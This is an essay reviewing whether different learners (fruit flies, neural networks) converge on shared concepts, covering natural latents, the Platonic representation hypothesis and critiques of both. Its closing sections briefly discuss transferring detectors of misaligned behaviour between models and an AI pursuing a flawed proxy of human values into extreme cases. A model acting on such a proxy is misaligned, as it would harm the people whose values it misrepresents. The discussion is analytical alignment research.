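A language model can match the majority's verdicts and still represent them in its own way. Fruit flies are a simpler case of the same problem. Their projection neurons respond to a given odour in much the same way in every fly, but they connect to Kenyon cells largely at random, so the odour activates a different set of Kenyon cells in each fly.

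### How flies with different wiring respond alike

The responses become more alike again at the next stage. In 2015, Toshihide Hige and colleagues recorded from the same output neurons in different flies and found that many responded to odours more similarly than expected by chance, though not identically.

Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, traced the similarity to pooling. They simulated pairs of flies, each with 50 channels, 2,000 Kenyon cells and an output neuron that received input from half of those cells. The two flies were randomly wired independently of each other but received the same 100 odours. The responses of Kenyon cells in corresponding positions correlated at only 0.06 between the two flies, but those of the output neurons correlated at 0.98. In recordings of the same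 output neuron in each of six locusts, the correlation was 0.66. Noise in real neurons and in the recordings probably explains much of the difference.

Pooling works because chance differences between cells largely cancel in a sum. In the earlier example of 2,000 cells, an odour that turns on 12 channels activates about 95 cells, give or take 10, whatever the wiring. One that turns on 15 activates about 218, give or take 14. An output neuron that sums all the cells will therefore respond more strongly to the second odour in practically every fly, even though the active cells differ from fly to fly.

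The total contains little information about which odour is present, because a different odour that turns on 12 channels also activates about 95 cells. When Mittal and colleagues created a second odour by shuffling the first odour's activity among the channels, the pooled response no longer distinguished the two consistently across flies. The locust recordings fit this account, since responses were more consistent across animals for pairs of odours at different concentrations than for pairs at the same concentration.

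The overlap between the responses to two odours is also similar in every fly, and it is more useful than the total. In the example, two odours that share 9 of their 12 channels have about 39 active cells in common, give or take six, in any fly. A shock during one odour will therefore affect the response to the other by a similar amount in every fly. *Synthesis of Conserved Odor Object Representations in a Random, Divergent-Convergent Network* (Endo, Tsuchimoto and Kazama, 2020) found that the relations between odours in the mushroom body are similar from fly to fly, and that a model with random wiring reproduces the cells' responses.

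Random wiring may not fully explain these relations. Yang, O'Connell and colleagues (*Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships*) also found the same relations in different flies, but the relations differed from those that random wiring predicts and better reflected which odours occur together in nature.

Experience can make output neurons differ more from one fly to another. These neurons are more similar across mutant flies that learn poorly than across normal flies, and in Mittal and colleagues' simulations, learning reduced the similarity.

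### When one learner's concept must be available to another

Flies have the same receptors, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept must carry over to a learner whose internal design may be completely different. Their answer concerns latents, variables that a learner infers instead of observing directly. A latent Λ is natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

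- *Mediation.* For a learner who knows Λ, one part gives no further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In the approximate version, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing either part is at most a small number of bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Wentworth's earlier version of redundancy required only that an observer could recover the latent when any one part was missing. When there are two parts, the earlier and later versions are the same, because an observer missing one part has one left.

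Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and we treat the first 500 flips as one part and the last 500 as the other. If the first half contains 350 heads, an observer who started with no opinion about the bias should expect about 70% heads in the second half. But an observer who already knows the bias is 0.7 learns nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. Either half alone also gives an estimate of the bias that is typically off by about two percentage points, so the bias approximately satisfies redundancy.

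Other variables meet only one of the conditions.

| Candidate | Does it make the halves independent? | Can an observer recover it from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| Whether heads or tails came up more often | No, because "more heads" fits a bias of 0.55 or 0.95 | Usually |
| The exact sequence of the first 500 flips | Yes | Only from the first half |

Whether redundancy holds depends on how the flips are divided into parts. If each of the 1,000 flips were a separate part, redundancy would fail badly, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias.

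Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each agent's latents must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Either half of the flips is enough to work out Alice's latent, so the information in it is common to both halves. Bob's latent accounts for everything the halves have in common, so it must contain that information too. For the converse, Bob can use the exact sequence of either the first or the second half as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of each of these only if either half alone is enough to work it out, which is the redundancy condition.

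The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell calculate how uncertain an observer who has seen one batch of 1,000 flips would be about which side came up more often in a second batch of the same size. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, or about 0.08 bits for batches of 500. Under the theorem, this error at most doubles, so anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in a batch of 500.

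The guarantee covers translation in only one direction unless both latents are natural. If Bob stores the whole first sequence, he can estimate the bias, but Alice can't reconstruct his sequence from the bias. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it. A system that encrypts everything internally, an example from Wentworth, could satisfy the theorem and remain unreadable in practice. The guarantee also requires the agents to agree on how to divide the world into parts.

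### When each part holds something unique

Natural latents don't always exist, and redundancy fails when a concept depends on information that only one part contains. Suppose a random eight-digit code opens a safe, and two people each know a different half. Someone who knows only one half still has 10,000 possibilities for the full code, or about 13.3 bits of uncertainty.

The two halves have nothing in common, so Bob can model both of them perfectly without any latent. He meets the theorem's conditions, but the code is not a function of anything he represents. The concept of "the right code" is useful to anyone who wants to open the safe, but other agents have no reason to form it.

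Moral verdicts can have the same structure. If one witness knows only that a man broke a promise, and another knows only that somebody's life was saved, neither can tell whether the man acted wrongly. The verdict is therefore not redundant over these two parts of the event. It may be nearly redundant over the reactions of people who know the whole story, because one person's reaction often predicts another's. Whether a concept is natural thus depends partly on which parts of the world a learner observes.

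### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell cite artificial neural networks as evidence that learners converge in practice. Their main source is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this comparison, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

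A vision model and a language model describe their inputs with different lists of numbers, so nobody can compare the lists directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead:

1. Take a collection of photographs with captions.
2. For each photograph, find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly.
3. For its caption, find the ten others that the language model represents most similarly.
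4. Count how many of the ten are the same in both lists, divide by ten, and average over the collection.

If two of the ten neighbours match, the score for that photograph is 0.2. With 1,024 pairs, chance alone gives about 0.01.

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of visual tasks had similar neighbours, while weaker models varied more. On captioned images from Wikipedia, the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models with a closer match also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

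Huh and colleagues attributed this convergence to broader training, which leaves models with fewer options because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. They also noted that convergence is limited when different senses pick up different information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. This is the same obstacle as in the example of the safe. In support of this limit, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found in 2025 that the match between models depends on how much information their inputs share and how much is unique to each.

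### What later tests found

The scores were low even in the original setting. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured 0.135 for one pair of models, meaning that between one and two of the ten neighbours matched on average. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of models that both processed images, or both processed text, stayed about as similar as before.

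A larger collection makes the test stricter. A collection of 1,024 items may contain only a few other vehicles, so both models match a photograph of a car to the same ones. With millions of items, the vision model may match it to cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to others about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the match between vision and language models remained stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions remove the difference.

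*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes a different problem, mainly with measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Representations with more dimensions look more alike by chance when the sample is small. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers are more likely to score high by chance.

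To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and recalculated the best match many times. They took the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed as the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

If τ is 0.40, the correction lowers an observed score of 0.50 to 0.17. One widely used measure of the whole arrangement had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the measure based on neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better models are therefore increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

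With only 1,024 items, sharing neighbours mostly means sharing broad categories, so the agreement that survives Gröger and colleagues' correction may be the coarse kind that Koepke and colleagues describe. But the correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that adjusting the best match across layers can remove the trend in the whole arrangement, so convergence at that level remains uncertain.

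Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it continues if the captions are clean and informative enough, though vision and language models still match each other much less closely than models of the same kind do.

Size may matter less than the method of training. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters that matches vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size do. Those larger models were trained to predict the next word. If models converged simply because they became more capable, a small model should not outdo much larger ones.

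Models can also look similar because people designed them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 after training. Part of the higher figure may come from the inflation that Gröger and colleagues identified, but learning can't explain any of it. The trained models were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, not in the layers that turn it into an answer.

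There is little evidence from outside images and text. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models. Neighbours matched better as the models improved, but the whole arrangement did not. This trend appeared only with the larger video models. In 2025 Hadgi and colleagues found a weaker match for models of three-dimensional shapes, unless they carefully selected which part of the representation to compare. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), models that predict the effects of actions are largely unexplored.

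Even strong convergence would not show that the models had found the only correct description of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. People took the photographs and wrote the captions used in training, and they decided what was worth recording, so models could become similar by learning the same human selection. A test with smell would be more informative, because people have few words for odours, so a model trained on text would have little to copy.

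### Whether concepts depend on the observer

Alfred Harwood argues in the essay *Abstractions are not Natural* that when two systems use the same abstractions, the reason is almost entirely that the systems are alike. Harwood lists four ways in which they must resemble each other:

- *Senses.* A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue.
- *Surroundings.* Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one.
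- *Constraints.* A system with unlimited memory can store every case separately and needs no categories.
- *Goals.* Honeybees distinguish dances that indicate the location of nectar, which people have no need to do.

A small game isolates the effect of goals on the concepts a learner forms. A player moves a cursor and flips pixels on a 6 × 6 board, where each pixel starts black or white at random. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another earns points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central 4 × 4 square. Both see the same board and must use a short program. The first player will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre".

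If the natural abstraction hypothesis applies only to systems that are similar in all four respects, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike. Harwood therefore challenges its defenders to name an abstraction that stays the same when senses, constraints and goals change.

The game is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that separate learners arrive at the same concepts, because its board does not abstract well. The pixels are random, so no part of the board contains information about any other part, and the only natural latent is an empty one. Any categories have to come from the players' goals. In a gearbox, by contrast, the rotation speed connects the parts regardless of anyone's goals. The game does show what to expect in domains that are more like the board than the gearbox.

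A defender of the hypothesis replies in a comment on the essay that natural abstractions take far less computing power or data to use than the alternatives. Predicting a gas by simulating every molecule, for example, would take exponentially more of either than using its temperature. Capable systems with many different goals should therefore adopt the same abstractions, though narrower systems may use only some of them. Having different senses delays this convergence but doesn't prevent it. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once science had advanced far enough.

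This reply makes the hypothesis testable, because the defender accepts that it would be false if highly capable systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge. The argument is strong for gases and gears, where a few quantities replace an astronomical number of details. It is weaker where a summary is not much shorter than the full description, or where no accurate summary exists. If every short description of an odour or a life leaves out something important, learners have to choose what to leave out, and their goals will influence the choice.

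Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made a more technical criticism in a 2023 review of the theory. They argued that its theorems described information in physical systems but did not establish which abstractions a trained system would use, and that few experiments addressed this question. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem deals directly with two agents and allows for approximation. But it assumes that both agents' latents fully explain what the parts have in common, and doesn't prove that training produces such latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited internal capacity to favour natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain what the parts have in common, but they present this as an intuition.

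### What weak convergence means for AI

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, hope that what they learn about one model will apply to others, but weak convergence limits how much will transfer. If models share neighbours but not distances, a detector that triggers when activity along a direction passes a threshold in one model may need a new threshold or a new direction in another. Explanations of broad categories such as animals and vehicles should transfer better than explanations of fine distinctions. For example, the closest matches between directions for misaligned behaviour came from models fine-tuned from the same original.

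Researchers can sometimes translate one model's internal representations into another's. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another through a small trained connection, and the combined model still worked. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. However, Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which models worked together even though their internal representations did not match, so a successful connection does not prove that two models have the same concepts.

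A human label for part of a model may also be correct only for familiar cases. Suppose a researcher finds a unit that responds to salmon, trout and cod but not to sparrows or horses, and labels it "fish". The unit may instead respond to streamlined animals that live in water. Both descriptions fit its responses to all five animals, but only the second includes dolphins. If the model's categories are natural latents, other learners in the same setting should draw nearly the same boundary, and the label is fairly safe. Without that assurance, researchers have to test the label on unusual cases, where mistakes are also hardest to anticipate.

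Some hopes for alignment depend on a capable system sharing the human concept of value, which designers could then find inside the system and set as its goal. If human values are not a natural abstraction, the system may have no single concept that corresponds to them. The designers might then find a rough substitute that matches human judgments in ordinary cases but fails in the extreme cases that a system pursuing a goal tends to seek out.

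### Learning the human concept from human text

The strongest reason for optimism is that a language model learns by predicting what people write, and people often write about what is cruel, fair or kind. To predict such text well, the model has to learn how people use these words. This doesn't depend on natural abstractions, because the model has to learn the usage even if the words refer to nothing that another kind of mind would notice.

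Harwood's point about honeybees supports this argument. People don't use the bees' categories in their own lives, but researchers have learned them through years of study because they wanted to understand bees. Training puts similar pressure on a language model to learn human categories. The redundancy condition may also hold for text even where it fails for events. No single fact about an act reveals whether it was cruel, but a learner would probably pick up much the same use of the word "cruel" from either of two large, separate samples of human writing.

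This is a good reason to expect that language models can represent human moral concepts, even if smell, people's lives and morality can't be summarized compactly. It is not evidence against Yudkowsky's point that the difficulty is making a system act on what it knows about human values. The argument is also weaker for systems that learn mainly by trial and error, or from measurements that people have not described.

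Text also helps most with situations that people have often discussed. People have written a great deal about broken promises, but very little about whether it is cruel to copy, pause or merge a conscious computer program. A model has few judgments about such programs to learn from, and people may not yet have a settled concept for it to learn.
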